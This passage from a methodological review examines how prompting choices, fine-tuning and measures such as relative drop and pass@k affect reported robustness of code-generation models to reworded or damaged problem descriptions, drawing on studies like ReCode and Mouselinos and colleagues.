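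(The scores for the four open-weight rows are at a temperature of 0.5.) Liu, Song and colleagues suggest that the two GPT-5 models already plan internally, so requiring an outline repeats that work and adds chances for error. A test on all the paired results found no significant difference between the prompts (p = 0.705). The paper still rejects the hypothesis of no difference, because the effects vary between models. The test doesn't support that conclusion, although an average near zero can hide real effects in opposite directions.

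For the robustness tests, they altered the docstrings in seven ways, left the function signatures alone, and used only DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen. The table gives the average size of the change in score, as a percentage of the original score:

| Change to the docstring | Code only | Pseudocode first |
|---|---|---|
| Changed case | 9.7 | 12.7 |
| Swapped letters | 15.8 | 16.7 |
| Replaced letters | 14.5 | 19.7 |
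| Added synonyms | 12.5 | 8.0 |
| Substituted synonyms | 16.3 | 6.4–8.0 |
| Different word endings | 10.1 | 22.1 |
| Translation and back | 10.3 | 6.4 |

The printed figure for substituted synonyms is a misprint, so the range here comes from that change's rank. Averaged over the seven changes, the figures for the two prompts are almost equal, at about 13% each. But a study that altered only word endings would find the models less than half as sensitive with the code-only prompt, while a study that used only translation would find them less sensitive with pseudocode. The figures ignore whether a score rose or fell, so a perturbation that raised a score by 10% would count the same as one that lowered it by 10%.

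The difference between the prompts was statistically significant for DeepSeek-Coder on both benchmarks, but for Qwen it was significant only on BigCodeBench, not on MHPP. So whether the prompt matters can depend on the benchmark, even for the same model.

Liu, Song and colleagues also added a warning that the docstring might contain typing errors, synonyms or paraphrases, with an instruction to infer the intended behaviour. On unaltered MHPP problems, the warning raised Qwen's score from 26.2% to 32.4% with the code-only prompt and from 27.6% to 31.0% with pseudocode, so the code-only prompt overtook pseudocode. Since these problems had no added errors or rewording to overlook, the gains must have another source, perhaps the instruction to infer the intended behaviour.

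Because of this, a fair RD requires the same instructions for the original and altered problems, even if those instructions make sense only for the altered ones. Suppose Qwen scored 28% (an invented figure) on altered problems with the warning. Using its 32.4% score on original problems with the same warning as the baseline gives an RD of 0.14. Using its 26.2% score on original problems without the warning gives an RD of −0.07, as if the alterations had helped.

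### Rewriting problems as stories

Some changes of wording raise scores. In *StoryCoder*, Jang, Han and Yoo (2026) had a language model choose a type of algorithm and a literary genre for each problem, then rewrite the problem as a story with an overview, constraints and sample inputs and outputs. The same model or a different one then tried to solve it. They tested 11 models on HumanEval, LiveCodeBench (recent contest and interview problems) and problems from the contest website CodeForces. Each model got ten attempts per problem, five with a story alone and five with a story plus the original text. The baseline was ten attempts with the original text alone.

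Rewriting the CodeForces problems as stories raised the score of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a closed model from Google, from 60.0% to 67.6%. An ordinary paraphrase lowered it to 50.5%. If we treat both rewrites as perturbations, the RD is −0.13 for the story and 0.16 for the paraphrase. A claim about "robustness to rewording" is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher specifies the kind of rewording.

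A story changes more than a problem's wording, though, because writing it includes choosing an algorithm, which is part of solving the problem. In the main experiment, Gemini wrote the stories for the eight open-weight models, so some of their gain may be due to Gemini. When three open-weight models wrote the stories instead, the eight models' average score on LiveCodeBench ranged from 26.1% to 29.4%, compared with 26.4% on the original problems and 32.2% with Gemini's stories. These scores aren't exactly comparable, because Jang and colleagues had to leave out problems for which the open-weight models wrote too few usable stories.

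Newer models gained less. With five attempts at each of the 175 LiveCodeBench problems, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite improved by 0.6 percentage points (one problem), Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 1.7 (three problems) and GPT-5.4 mini by 2.3 (four problems). All three improved, but gains this small could easily come from chance.

The clearest evidence that a prompting method can change a robustness estimate is a test in which Jang and colleagues removed the sample inputs and outputs. With the original wording, Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 60.0% to 35.1% on CodeForces, an RD of 0.42. With stories, it fell from 67.6% to 57.4%, an RD of 0.15. Across the three benchmarks, the same model with the same weights lost an average of 14.2 points with the original wording and 5.1 with stories. If Gemini saw the samples while writing the stories, the stories may have kept some of that information, which would make the loss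 with stories look too small. Even so, testing one model with the original wording and another with stories could show a large difference in robustness between two identical models.

Even when every model is tested with the same prompting method, the ranking can depend on which method is used. With ten plain attempts on CodeForces, Claude 3.5 Haiku solved 47.2% of the problems and GPT-4.1 mini solved 38.9%. When Jang and colleagues asked both models to reason step by step, Haiku fell to 19.6% and GPT-4.1 mini rose to 43.0%.

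A prompt also affects robustness by including or omitting cues that a model can fall back on. In *The Impact of Prompt Programming on Function-Level Code Generation*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mistral on 221 Python tasks, using all 32 combinations of five additions to a prompt. The additions were a function signature, two input-output pairs, a list of available packages, a request for step-by-step reasoning and an instruction to act as a careful software developer. The signature and the input-output pairs helped most, and combining additions usually brought no further benefit. Khojah and colleagues call the pairs "few-shot" examples, although the pairs describe the function to be written and aren't separate solved problems.

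Their result suggests that a damaged docstring should do less harm when the signature is intact. Liu, Song and colleagues left the signature intact in their tests, so the same typing errors might do more harm in a prompt without one. Khojah and colleagues didn't alter the task descriptions, but their design could be used to test this by running every combination on both original and altered problems and seeing which cues reduce RD.

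### Whether examples help models that reason at length

Since about 2024, developers have trained many models to reason at length before they answer. Some do this whatever the prompt requests. Liu, Song and colleagues had to leave the open-weight GPT-OSS-20B out of their comparison of prompts because it reasoned even when they asked for code alone. Few-shot prompts may also affect such models differently from others, so giving every model the same examples may not make a comparison fair.

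In its 2025 report on the reasoning model R1, DeepSeek says that few-shot prompts consistently lower the model's performance, and recommends describing the problem and the desired output format directly. *Absurd World* (2026) supports this advice with results on reasoning problems set in worlds with unusual rules. A later version of R1 solved every problem without examples, but with them its accuracy fell to between 0.88 and 0.98, depending on the rules. Examples also lowered the accuracy of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which isn't a reasoning model, from 0.89 to 0.67 under one set of rules, but Qwen-2.5-72B stayed at 0.97 or above with examples under every set.

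*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) reports similar results for strong models on tests that include GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The models usually scored no higher with eight worked examples than with none, even though the researchers tried several ways of choosing the examples. The paper's explanation is that examples mainly show a strong model how to format its answer, which would fit the tiny effect of the added example in *PROBE*.

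Examples can matter much more in agent tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions towards a goal. In *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios* (2025), GPT-4o scored 89% on one such task with examples and 5% without them. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 84% to 11%. Reasoning models depended less on examples, although they also did worse without them on some tasks. Agent tasks may depend more on examples because the model has to learn what actions are available and how to write them, which a programming problem with a clear signature doesn't require.

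None of these three papers tested altered programming problems, so the effect of examples on a reasoning model's RD is unknown. Examples might distract the model from a damaged description, or they might supply a format that the damage had obscured. A shared few-shot prompt could therefore hurt a reasoning model while helping the ordinary model it is compared with. Testing both models with and without examples would show whether this happens.

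## Studies that set a prompted closed model beside fine-tuned open ones

Some researchers prompt every model in a study and then fine-tune only the ones they are able to train. In 2023, Mouselinos and colleagues gave altered HumanEval and MBPP problems to Codex and several open-weight models. They then fine-tuned a few small open-weight models, but not Codex, on altered problems to see whether the alterations would lower their scores less. Only the prompting experiment treated all the models alike, so only its results can support a comparison between Codex and the open-weight models.

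### Removing names and keywords

Mouselinos and colleagues divide each problem into a name block (the function's name and inputs), a description block (the task in words), and an example block (input-output pairs). MBPP's prompts have no such pairs, so the researchers generated three per problem from the reference solutions. The alterations remove cues about the task from one or two blocks at a time.

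Renaming changes the function's name to `func`, in the examples as well. For word removal, a small language model called KeyBERT picks out keywords in the description. A keyword can be removed only if it is related to programming and a word close to it in meaning remains elsewhere in the problem. Both checks use a similarity score with a threshold of 0.7. For a function that reverses a list and returns its second item, KeyBERT picks out "reverse", "list", "return" and "second". Only "list" can be removed, because the function's name and the input type still show that the input is a list.

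The remaining text can be awkward. One HumanEval description lost the words "two strings", which left the input described only as "a and b". Bloom, an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters, solved the original but failed the altered version, even though the function's signature still gave both types.

To check that the problems could still be understood, the researchers had Codex v2 compute how probable each text was. By this measure, the most severe alteration was 94.6% similar to the originals, compared with 78.4% when they skipped the check for a remaining close word. But the measure shows how natural a text looks, not whether it still determines the answer. Codex v2 was also one of the models being tested.

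The table gives the HumanEval scores, in per cent, of Codex v2 and CodeParrot, an open-weight model with 1.5 billion parameters. The RDs in brackets are calculated from those scores.

| Change | Codex v2, pass@1 | CodeParrot, pass@1 | Codex v2, pass@100 | CodeParrot, pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4 | 4.1 | 91.4 | 17.8 |
| One keyword removed | 36.0 (0.27) | 3.9 (0.05) | 86.2 (0.06) | 13.2 (0.26) |
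| All removable keywords removed | 37.1 (0.25) | 3.6 (0.12) | 73.7 (0.19) | 11.1 (0.38) |
| Examples removed | 41.4 (0.16) | 3.7 (0.10) | 81.0 (0.11) | 14.3 (0.20) |
| Function renamed | 44.5 (0.10) | 3.8 (0.07) | 90.4 (0.01) | 12.5 (0.30) |
| Renamed, one keyword removed | 29.8 (0.40) | 3.3 (0.20) | 74.4 (0.19) | 9.5 (0.47) |
| Renamed, examples removed | 34.1 (0.31) | 3.7 (0.10) | 72.5 (0.21) | 11.8 (0.34) |
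| Renamed, all removable keywords removed | 24.2 (0.51) | 2.1 (0.49) | 68.7 (0.25) | 8.9 (0.50) |

Removing more cues usually lowered performance more, but Codex did slightly better at pass@1 with all the removable keywords gone than with one gone.

Across the models in the main results, renaming alone lowered scores by 19% on average. Mouselinos and colleagues attribute this to memorisation, where a familiar name leads a model to copy code that went with it in training. CodeParrot's training data is public, so they could look for such copying, and found several cases. Asked to write `tostring`, which should convert an element to text, CodeParrot wrote a call to `toxml()` that also appears in a file in its training data. With the function renamed to `func`, it wrote `str(element)`, which is correct. So renaming can help when the original name was misleading. But a model that does worse without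 the name may not have memorised anything, and the researchers could not search Codex's training data for copied code.

### Points, shares and the number of attempts

Renaming the function and dropping all the removable keywords lowered Codex's pass@1 by 25.2 percentage points and CodeParrot's by 2.0. These losses were almost the same share of each model's original score, 51% for Codex and 49% for CodeParrot, although the difference in points makes CodeParrot look more than twelve times as robust.

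Measuring the drop in points favours weak models, because a model can't lose more points than it scored. CodeParrot originally solved only about seven of the 164 problems, so it couldn't have lost more than 4.1 points. RD removes this advantage, but it is unreliable when the original score is so low. The paper gives a spread of 0.3 points either way for CodeParrot's altered score, which would put its RD anywhere between 0.41 and 0.56. Codex's RD of 0.51 falls inside that range, so we can't tell which model lost the smaller share of its score.

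The number of attempts matters as much as the choice between points and shares. CodeParrot has the lower RD in all seven altered rows of the table at pass@1, but Codex has the lower RD in all of them at pass@100.

This happens partly because pass@100 can stay almost the same when a strong model's success rate per attempt drops sharply. Suppose an alteration halves each model's chance of solving a certain problem in one attempt. If the strong model's chance falls from 50% to 25%, it will still almost certainly succeed at least once in 100 attempts. If the weak model's chance falls from 1% to 0.5%, its chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts falls from 63% to 39%.

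The paper is also somewhat ambiguous about which score it divides the change in score by. The pseudocode in its appendix uses the altered score, which would make Codex's loss 104%. The averages in the main text, such as a loss of about 40% for the most severe alteration, are consistent with dividing by the original score.

The best measure depends on the question. Someone choosing a model for badly worded requests should look at the scores on the altered problems, where Codex does far better than CodeParrot (24.2% against 2.1%). To learn how much each model depends on a cue, one could compare them only on problems that both solved in their original form, but CodeParrot solves too few for that to work.

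Comparing models of more similar ability is safer. CodeGen-Mono, a version of CodeGen with 6 billion weights and extra training on Python, solved 26.1% of HumanEval at pass@1. It lost 56% of that score under the most severe alteration, while Codex lost 51% of its own. At pass@100 on HumanEval, CodeGen-Mono lost 65% and Codex 25%. On MBPP, CodeGen-Mono lost 65% and Codex 21% at pass@1, and 40% and 26% at pass@100. Codex lost the smaller share in all four comparisons, although pass@100 again favours the stronger model. Both models got the same prompts and the researchers fine-tuned neither, so this is reasonable evidence that Codex coped better with these alterations when prompted. It is not known what in its training made the difference.

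### The training that Codex did not get

For the training experiment, Mouselinos and colleagues altered MBPP problems in the same ways and fine-tuned three CodeParrot models on them, with 110 million, 350 million and 1.5 billion weights. They also fine-tuned each model on unaltered MBPP problems, as a control, and tested everything on HumanEval. These are the pass@100 scores of the largest model, averaged over 15 runs:

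| HumanEval problems | No fine-tuning | Clean fine-tuning | Fine-tuning on altered problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.8% | 17.8% | 17.8% |
| One keyword removed | 13.2% | 13.2% | 14.1% |
| Function renamed | 12.5% | 12.5% | 13.8% |
| Renamed, examples removed | 11.8% | 11.8% | 13.7% |
| Renamed, all removable keywords removed | 8.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% |

Clean fine-tuning changed almost nothing, and the gains with altered problems were small. With renamed functions, the model gained 1.3 points, or about two problems, a quarter of what it had lost to renaming. Under the most severe alteration, it recovered only 0.5 of the 8.9 points it had lost.

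The control is the most useful part of this design because it suggests that the gains came from the alterations and not simply from more practice on short Python problems. But clean fine-tuning did not change the score on the original problems, so training on such a small set may have taught the model very little. The result is therefore weak evidence about clean fine-tuning in general, and Liu and colleagues found a larger effect in 2026.

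A small version of Bloom (560 million weights) gave similar results. Its pass@100 score with renamed functions rose from 10.7% to 10.9% after training on altered MBPP problems, and to 11.3% when the training set also included altered contest problems, which had much longer descriptions. Mouselinos and colleagues suggest that long descriptions teach a model to use more of the context. However, the run with contest problems also used three times the learning rate and batches four times as large, so the longer descriptions weren't the only difference. Adding contest problems to CodeParrot's training didn't help.

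Larger CodeParrot models gained more. With renamed functions, the gains at pass@100 were 0.4, 0.6 and 1.3 points, from the smallest model to the largest. These three small models from one family are a poor basis for predicting that Codex would have gained even more. The paper estimates Codex at 175 billion weights, which is more than a hundred times their size. Codex also had little to recover on this test, since renaming had lowered its score by only one point.

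Mouselinos and colleagues had no access to Codex's weights, and they also lacked the hardware to fine-tune very large models. Bloom's 176 billion weights were public, but they only prompted it through a service, since their four GPUs were nowhere near enough to train a model of that size. Even if OpenAI had published Codex's weights, the study would probably still have lacked a fine-tuned Codex.

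The study tested CodeParrot before and after training on altered problems, so we can calculate how misleading a mixed comparison would have been. After training, CodeParrot's pass@1 score under the most severe alteration was 2.4%, for an RD of 0.41. Prompted Codex had an RD of 0.51, so the fine-tuned CodeParrot appears more robust by about 0.10. But CodeParrot's RD before training was 0.49, so only about 0.02 of the gap is a difference between the models under prompting, and the other 0.07 or so comes from the training. Even the training effect rests on a rise in pass@1 from 2.1% to 2.4%, which is half a problem.

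The study found that all the models lost performance when given the same altered problems, and that training on such problems helped a few small models slightly more than fine-tuning on unaltered ones did. It doesn't show whether Codex would have gained from the same training, and its results can't be used to rank Codex against a fine-tuned CodeParrot.

Mouselinos and colleagues don't claim such a ranking. They also don't suggest few-shot prompting as a substitute for the training that Codex didn't receive, and they never put altered problems with solutions into a prompt.

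### GPT-4 against 17 models

In *Prompt Engineering or Fine-Tuning*, Shin, Tang and colleagues (2023) compared GPT-4 with 17 other models at writing, summarising and translating code. They describe the 17 models as fine-tuned. They didn't alter any problems, so the study tests ability, not robustness. It is still a useful case because the two sides differ in much more than the models.

GPT-4 received three kinds of automated prompt: a basic request, the same request with three solved examples, and a request tailored to the task. For writing code, the tailored prompt told the model to consider carefully the steps that the function required. The scores are pass@1:

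| Model and prompt | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, basic | 69.5% | 39.6% |
| GPT-4, three examples | 64.6% | 40.6% |
| GPT-4, tailored | 74.4% | 39.4% |
| Best competing entry | 65.8% | 67.7% |

With the tailored prompt, GPT-4 was 8.6 points ahead on HumanEval and 28.3 points behind on MBPP. This is strange because both benchmarks consist of short Python functions and MBPP is meant for beginners.

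The most likely explanation is the prompt. As printed, the basic and tailored templates contain only an instruction and the problem's description. One MBPP problem asks for the volume of a cube, and its tests call a function named `volume_cube`. If GPT-4 isn't told the name and calls its function `cube_volume`, it fails every test even if the function works. HumanEval avoids this because each problem includes the function's name. The templates also require the whole program to be on a single line, which is awkward in Python, where line breaks and indentation are part of the syntax.

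In *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota, 2026), GPT-4o solved 84.9% of 355 MBPP problems when given the function signature and the description but no examples. GPT-4o is a later model than GPT-4 and was tested on a different set of problems, so the prompt may not account for the whole 45-point difference. Still, GPT-4 could very likely solve more than 40% of MBPP.

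Shin and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 lacked knowledge specific to the data set because nobody had fine-tuned it. If the missing knowledge was mostly function names, the researchers could have supplied them in the prompt.

The competing models' scores have problems too, because Shin and colleagues took them from public leaderboards and didn't rerun the models. They tested GPT-4 on 500 MBPP problems, but MBPP also has an edited subset. According to the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of research papers, MBPP's creators revised 426 problems, for example to make the wording less ambiguous or the function signature more normal. Shin and colleagues don't establish which version each leaderboard entry used. They also had no repeated runs of the competing models, so they couldn't test whether the differences were statistically significant.

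The top competing entry on both benchmarks was CodeT running on davinci-002, a closed OpenAI model. With CodeT, the model writes many programs and many tests, and CodeT picks a program by checking which ones agree with each other. This doesn't change any weights, so it isn't fine-tuning in the usual sense. The 28.3-point gap is therefore between two prompted OpenAI models, one of which had extra sampling and selection. The second-best MBPP score, 66.2%, belongs to StarCoder2. The paper lists StarCoder2's starting point as StarCoder2 itself, so it is unclear what fine-tuning for the task it had received, if any.

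The translation results show more about what examples in a prompt can do. Shin and colleagues measured how often a translated function matched the reference exactly. From Java to C#, GPT-4 scored 5.5% with the basic prompt and 34.1% with three examples, while the best competing model scored 66.6%. GPT-4 scored low partly because it didn't follow the data set's conventions. The keyword `virtual` appeared in 431 of the 1,000 reference translations, but GPT-4 never wrote it with the basic prompt. A few examples conveyed some of these conventions, and training on the data set conveyed more. These scores are weak evidence of which model translates code better, because a translation can work perfectly without matching the reference.

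Shin and colleagues also had 27 graduate students and 10 software professionals work with GPT-4 in conversation, asking for changes until they were satisfied or five minutes had passed. The abstract reports that this significantly improved performance over automated prompting. For writing code, the claimed gain is 18.3 points on BLEU, which measures how closely a text's word sequences match those of a reference.

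That figure compares the best result that any participant achieved with the result of the tailored prompt:

| Method, writing code | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 57.3 |
| Tailored prompt | 50.9 |
| Conversation, average | 53.2 |
| Conversation, best | 69.2 |

The average conversation did worse than the basic prompt. About 12 people worked on each sample, and the best of a dozen attempts will usually beat a single attempt even if conversation adds nothing. There were also only six samples per task. The experiment doesn't show that conversation closes a gap with fine-tuned models, which nobody tested on the same samples. Conversation may well help, though, since the share of participants who rated the responses good or better rose from 83.8% after the first answer to 94.6% at the end.

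### Newer comparisons on unfamiliar languages and workflows

By 2025, strong models had little left to gain on ordinary Python exercises, and similar comparisons moved to tasks that the models had rarely seen in training. Giagnorio and colleagues tested Gleam and MoonBit, two new programming languages with very little public code. Marquez Ayala, Bechard and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tune an SLM or Prompt an LLM?*, worked on business workflows at the software company ServiceNow, such as reassigning a user's open support cases when the user leaves. Nair, Kowalczyk and colleagues (2026), in *SLM Finetuning for Natural Language to Domain Specific Code Generation in Production*, did much the same for Microsoft's workflow language. ("SLM" stands for small language model.)

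| Study | Models only prompted | Models fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Giagnorio and colleagues | GPT-4o, o3-mini | Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, Qwen 3 32B |
| Marquez Ayala and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B | Mistral-Nemo-12B |
| Nair and colleagues | GPT-4 | An older Codex model, GPT-4o-mini, several Mistral and Phi models |

None of these studies reworded the problems, so they don't measure robustness. They do show how much the winner depends on which models and methods a study pairs.

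The models struggled in the new languages mostly because they did not know the syntax. GPT-4o solved 91.2% of the HumanEval problems in Python but 7.6% in Gleam, and about two-thirds of its failures in the new languages were syntax errors. Adding five solved Gleam examples to the prompt, chosen for their similarity to the problem, doubled its score to 15.5%. Giagnorio and colleagues drew these examples from the same collection they used for fine-tuning, which held 13,534 functions in Gleam and 2,444 in MoonBit. This makes the comparison fairer than most, although a prompted model still saw only five functions at a time.

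They also prompted the Qwen models before fine-tuning them, and on the same Qwen model, fine-tuning beat few-shot prompting. Yet on MoonBit, a prompted o3-mini slightly outscored a fine-tuned Qwen 3. Someone who saw only that pair would conclude the opposite, that prompting works better than fine-tuning.

The best results came from a method that outsiders can't use on a closed model at all. Giagnorio and colleagues took a base model, which hadn't yet learned to follow instructions, and continued its general training on code files and documentation in the new language. They then restored its ability to follow instructions by adding the difference between two published sets of weights:

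new weights = base weights after training on the language + (instruction-following weights − original base weights)

This raised pass@1 above 25% on a set of hard problems where no model had exceeded about 1% without help. The improvement is an advantage for a company that needs support for a rare language, though GPT-4o might have gained as much from the same treatment.

As a check on the small model in the ServiceNow study, Marquez Ayala and colleagues also prompted an instruction-following version of Mistral-Nemo-12B that had no training on workflows. It did poorly throughout, while the fine-tuned version beat every prompted model on complete workflows. The training evidently made a large difference, though the two versions aren't perfectly matched because the fine-tuning started from the base model. The fine-tuned model led the large prompted models by 7.2% on workflows that expert users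 had requested and by 12.4% on workflows from ten customers' systems.

The fine-tuned model's lead was larger on the customers' workflows, even though these contained steps and table names missing from the training data. The wording of the requests may explain this. Annotators wrote the requests for the customers' workflows, much as they had for most of the training data, while the expert users wrote their own. All the models did worse on the expert users' requests. The fine-tuned model may therefore have benefited from training on annotators' phrasing.

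Another part of the lead came from steps missed by the search system that suggested possible steps to each model. For workflow outlines, the fine-tuned model scored 77.5 and GPT-4o 70.5. When Marquez Ayala and colleagues ensured that the suggestions included every necessary step, the scores rose to 78.8 and 74.7, which cut the gap from 7.0 points to 4.1. The fine-tuned model had apparently learned some of the steps already, so its score fell less when the search missed them.

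On workflows with loops, however, the fine-tuned model scored lower than Gemini 2.0 Flash (64.1 against 72.7), though only 22 workflows had loops. The scores measure how closely a workflow resembles a single reference workflow in structure, so a different workflow that did the job equally well would score lower. This probably favours a model trained on the same company's workflows.

Model size clearly affected the outcome. GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini did badly, while GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B came fairly close to the fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning would have looked far superior if the study had prompted only the "mini" models, and it might have shown no advantage over a stronger prompted model. All of these models are old by the standards of late 2026. We also don't know what fine-tuning would have done for the larger ones. Llama's weights are public, but Marquez Ayala and colleagues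 considered only models with fewer than 15 billion weights for fine-tuning, to limit the hardware needed.

The Microsoft study shows that "closed" depends on who is doing the research. Nair and colleagues could fine-tune an older Codex model and GPT-4o-mini. They trained on 68,000 pairs of requests and workflows, and gave GPT-4 five examples from the same collection with each request. Their measure of similarity is

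similarity = length of the longest shared sequence of actions / number of actions in the longer workflow

If the reference has four actions and the model writes five, of which three match in the right order, the similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. GPT-4 with examples and the fine-tuned Codex without them both averaged 0.70. GPT-4's workflows failed to parse 2.1% of the time, and Codex's 3.8%. By this measure, a few well-chosen examples made GPT-4 as good as an older model trained on the whole collection, but the measure doesn't check whether a workflow does what the user wanted.

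GPT-4 may also have been the more capable model to begin with, and Nair and colleagues didn't report results for a fine-tuned GPT-4. Their fine-tuned models also did slightly better when the prompt included retrieved examples, so testing a model with only fine-tuning or only prompting may understate what it can do.

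## Experiments that vary the share of altered training data

When every model in a study is open-weight, researchers can prepare them all in the same ways and measure how much each preparation matters. Liu and colleagues did this in 2026 with five small models: CodeGen-2B, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, CodeLlama-7B, StarCoderBase-1B and StarCoderBase-3B. They ran CodeLlama at both 32-bit and 16-bit numerical precision, which made six configurations. They varied what share of the fine-tuning data was altered and how it was altered.

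### 33 fine-tuned versions of each configuration

A little over half of the 30,087 instructions in the training set are about Python. Liu and colleagues altered only the natural-language parts and used one of their nine methods on each altered item. They then made these versions of each configuration:

| Training data | Versions |
|---|---|
| Clean | 1 |
| Altered by one method | 9 |
| Altered by all the methods of one level (character, word or sentence) | 3 |
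| Altered by methods from all three levels | 1 |
| 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% altered, with three random draws of each | 15 |
| A quarter, half, double or triple the amount of data, 60% altered | 4 |

They tested on MBPP and on 161 of the HumanEval problems, but the paper gives pass@1 scores only for HumanEval, where each problem accounts for about 0.6 percentage points. Some scores, such as 15.3%, don't correspond to a whole number of problems out of 161, so they probably average several programs or runs instead of scoring only the most likely program for each problem.

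### Clean fine-tuning produced most of the gain

The table gives pass@1 on the original HumanEval problems, then on problems with alterations from all three levels, with the RD in brackets. The last column is for models trained only on altered items from all three levels.

| Configuration | No fine-tuning | Clean fine-tuning | Fine-tuning on altered problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoderBase-1B | 15.3 → 3.0 (0.80) | 21.3 → 17.9 (0.16) | 20.2 → 17.7 (0.12) |
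| StarCoderBase-3B | 20.2 → 3.1 (0.85) | 25.3 → 23.6 (0.07) | 24.3 → 23.8 (0.02) |
| CodeGen-2B | 14.3 → 4.7 (0.67) | 13.8 → 14.3 (−0.04) | 14.2 → 14.7 (−0.04) |
| CodeLlama-7B, 32-bit | 28.7 → 3.2 (0.89) | 35.4 → 25.4 (0.28) | 33.0 → 29.3 (0.11) |
| CodeLlama-7B, 16-bit | 28.6 → 3.1 (0.89) | 37.9 → 31.3 (0.17) | 37.5 → 33.0 (0.12) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 49.4 → 20.2 (0.59) | 51.5 → 45.2 (0.12) | 50.0 → 42.4 (0.15) |
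| Average | 26.1 → 6.2 (0.782) | 30.9 → 26.3 (0.128) | 29.9 → 26.8 (0.082) |

Fine-tuning on altered problems lowered the average RD by 0.700, from 0.782 to 0.082. But clean fine-tuning lowered it by 0.654 with no deliberate alterations in the training data. Without the clean condition, Liu and colleagues would have overestimated the effect of the altered data by a factor of about 15.

Better programming skill can't explain much of this, because clean fine-tuning raised the average score by only 4.8 points on the original problems, compared with 20.1 points on the altered ones. The clearest case is CodeGen, whose score on the altered problems tripled after clean fine-tuning while its score on the original problems fell slightly, from 14.3% to 13.8%. Before fine-tuning, CodeGen could evidently already solve about as many problems as it could afterward, but something about the altered prompts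 kept it from doing so.

DeepSeek-Coder's ranking also depends on how the model is prepared. It has the lowest RD of the six configurations without fine-tuning and the highest after fine-tuning on altered problems.

### Whether the untuned scores measure fragility

One explanation is that the untuned models could handle altered descriptions but needed the right elicitation. They may have continued a garbled description with careless code, as Codex did after buggy code. Training on instructions and answers teaches a model to treat the description as a request. If so, most of the apparent fragility comes from the elicitation method.

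A more mundane possibility is that the alterations damaged the format of the prompt. Suppose the software that rewrote a description also lost the quotation marks that close it, as in this invented example:

```python
def count_vowels(text):
    """Return the numbre of vowels in text, ignoring case.
```

An untuned model might continue the description instead of writing code. It would then fail in the same way whether the rewriting had added a typo or changed the tense.

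The untuned scores have this pattern. StarCoderBase-1B had an RD of 0.85 with character changes, 0.81 with word changes and 0.78 with sentence changes, so the kind of alteration hardly mattered. After clean fine-tuning, the RDs were 0.33, 0.14 and 0.11. These differences are much more natural, since typing errors garble a text more than a change of tense does.

An earlier test of the same CodeGen model also makes the untuned RDs look too high. *ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) applied the same nine methods to HumanEval, plus a tenth that disturbed the spaces between words. CodeGen solved 14.0% of the original problems in *ReCode* and 14.3% in the newer study. But in *ReCode* its RD was 0.30 for typing errors, 0.43 for random capitals, 0.13 for the future tense and −0.04 for the past tense. The average over the nine methods was 0.22, even though the model had to solve all five altered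 versions of a problem to get credit, while Liu and colleagues report 0.67. CodeGen's RD in *ReCode* came close to that, at 0.65, only when the model had to solve every version made by all ten methods, up to 50 per problem.

The two studies may have used different settings, and heavier typing errors would do more damage. That explanation is less convincing for sentence-level changes, because a change such as putting a sentence into the past tense has no obvious degrees of severity. Details of the rewriting can still matter. Wang and colleagues found that the standard rewriting tool could corrupt programming terms in a description, so they used a parser to find the names of functions, variables and types and protected them from changes.

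A check of code quality also suggests a format problem. In a sample of CodeGen's programs, Liu and colleagues counted eight syntax errors before fine-tuning and none after either kind of fine-tuning. A model that had misread a description would more likely write a valid program for the wrong task. However, two of the researchers independently reviewed the altered data sets, and untuned DeepSeek-Coder still solved 20.2% of the altered problems, so any format fault can't have ruined every prompt.

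The tuned models may also have had better prompts. Liu and colleagues adapted their training and testing procedure from *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (He, Vero and colleagues, 2024). In that paper, an untuned model gets only the beginning of the program, while a tuned model gets an instruction that describes the task, followed by the same beginning. Liu and colleagues don't specify whether they kept this difference. They may well have, because their scores on the original problems are close to those of He and colleagues, who found that clean fine-tuning raised StarCoder-1B from 14.9% to 20.4%. If so, "fine-tuning" in the table means new weights plus a clearer prompt, and a clear instruction could help a model solve a problem despite a damaged docstring.

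The format explanations seem more likely than a real sensitivity to wording to explain most of the 0.78, because the losses are so flat and so much larger than those in *ReCode*. If so, the untuned RDs are a poor measure of how well the models understand altered language. A simple test would be to give the untuned models the same instruction template and inspect their failed programs. Until then, the comparison between clean and altered fine-tuning is the more trustworthy part of the study, because the models on both sides trained in the same way.

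### What the altered examples added

Compared with clean fine-tuning, fine-tuning on altered problems raised the average score on altered problems by half a point, which is less than one problem. It lowered the score on the original problems by one point. The average RD improved from 0.128 to 0.082 partly because the score on the original problems fell.

An improvement in RD can be misleading, as it was for StarCoderBase-1B. Training on altered data lowered the model's score on altered problems from 17.9% to 17.7%, but its RD still improved from 0.16 to 0.12 because its score on the original problems fell by more. A user with badly worded requests would have done no better with the version trained on altered data.

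The 32-bit version of CodeLlama gained more from altered training data, rising from 25.4% to 29.3% on altered problems, a difference of about six problems. But the 16-bit version had already reached 31.3% after clean fine-tuning. The two versions scored almost the same before any training, yet after clean fine-tuning they differed by 5.9 points, which is more than the 3.9 points the 32-bit version gained from altered data. This suggests that fine-tuning results can vary more than the study's five random seeds showed. Without the 32-bit configuration, the average benefit of altered data falls from 0.046 to 0.021 in RD.

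For DeepSeek-Coder, the altered data made every result slightly worse, including the RD. Liu and colleagues point out that this model was already the most robust, which left less room for improvement. It was also the best of the six at programming, so its results are the best available indication of how more capable models would respond, although a single small model is weak evidence. CodeGen's RD was negative because it scored half a point higher on altered problems than on the originals after either kind of fine-tuning. That difference amounts to less than one problem and is probably noise.

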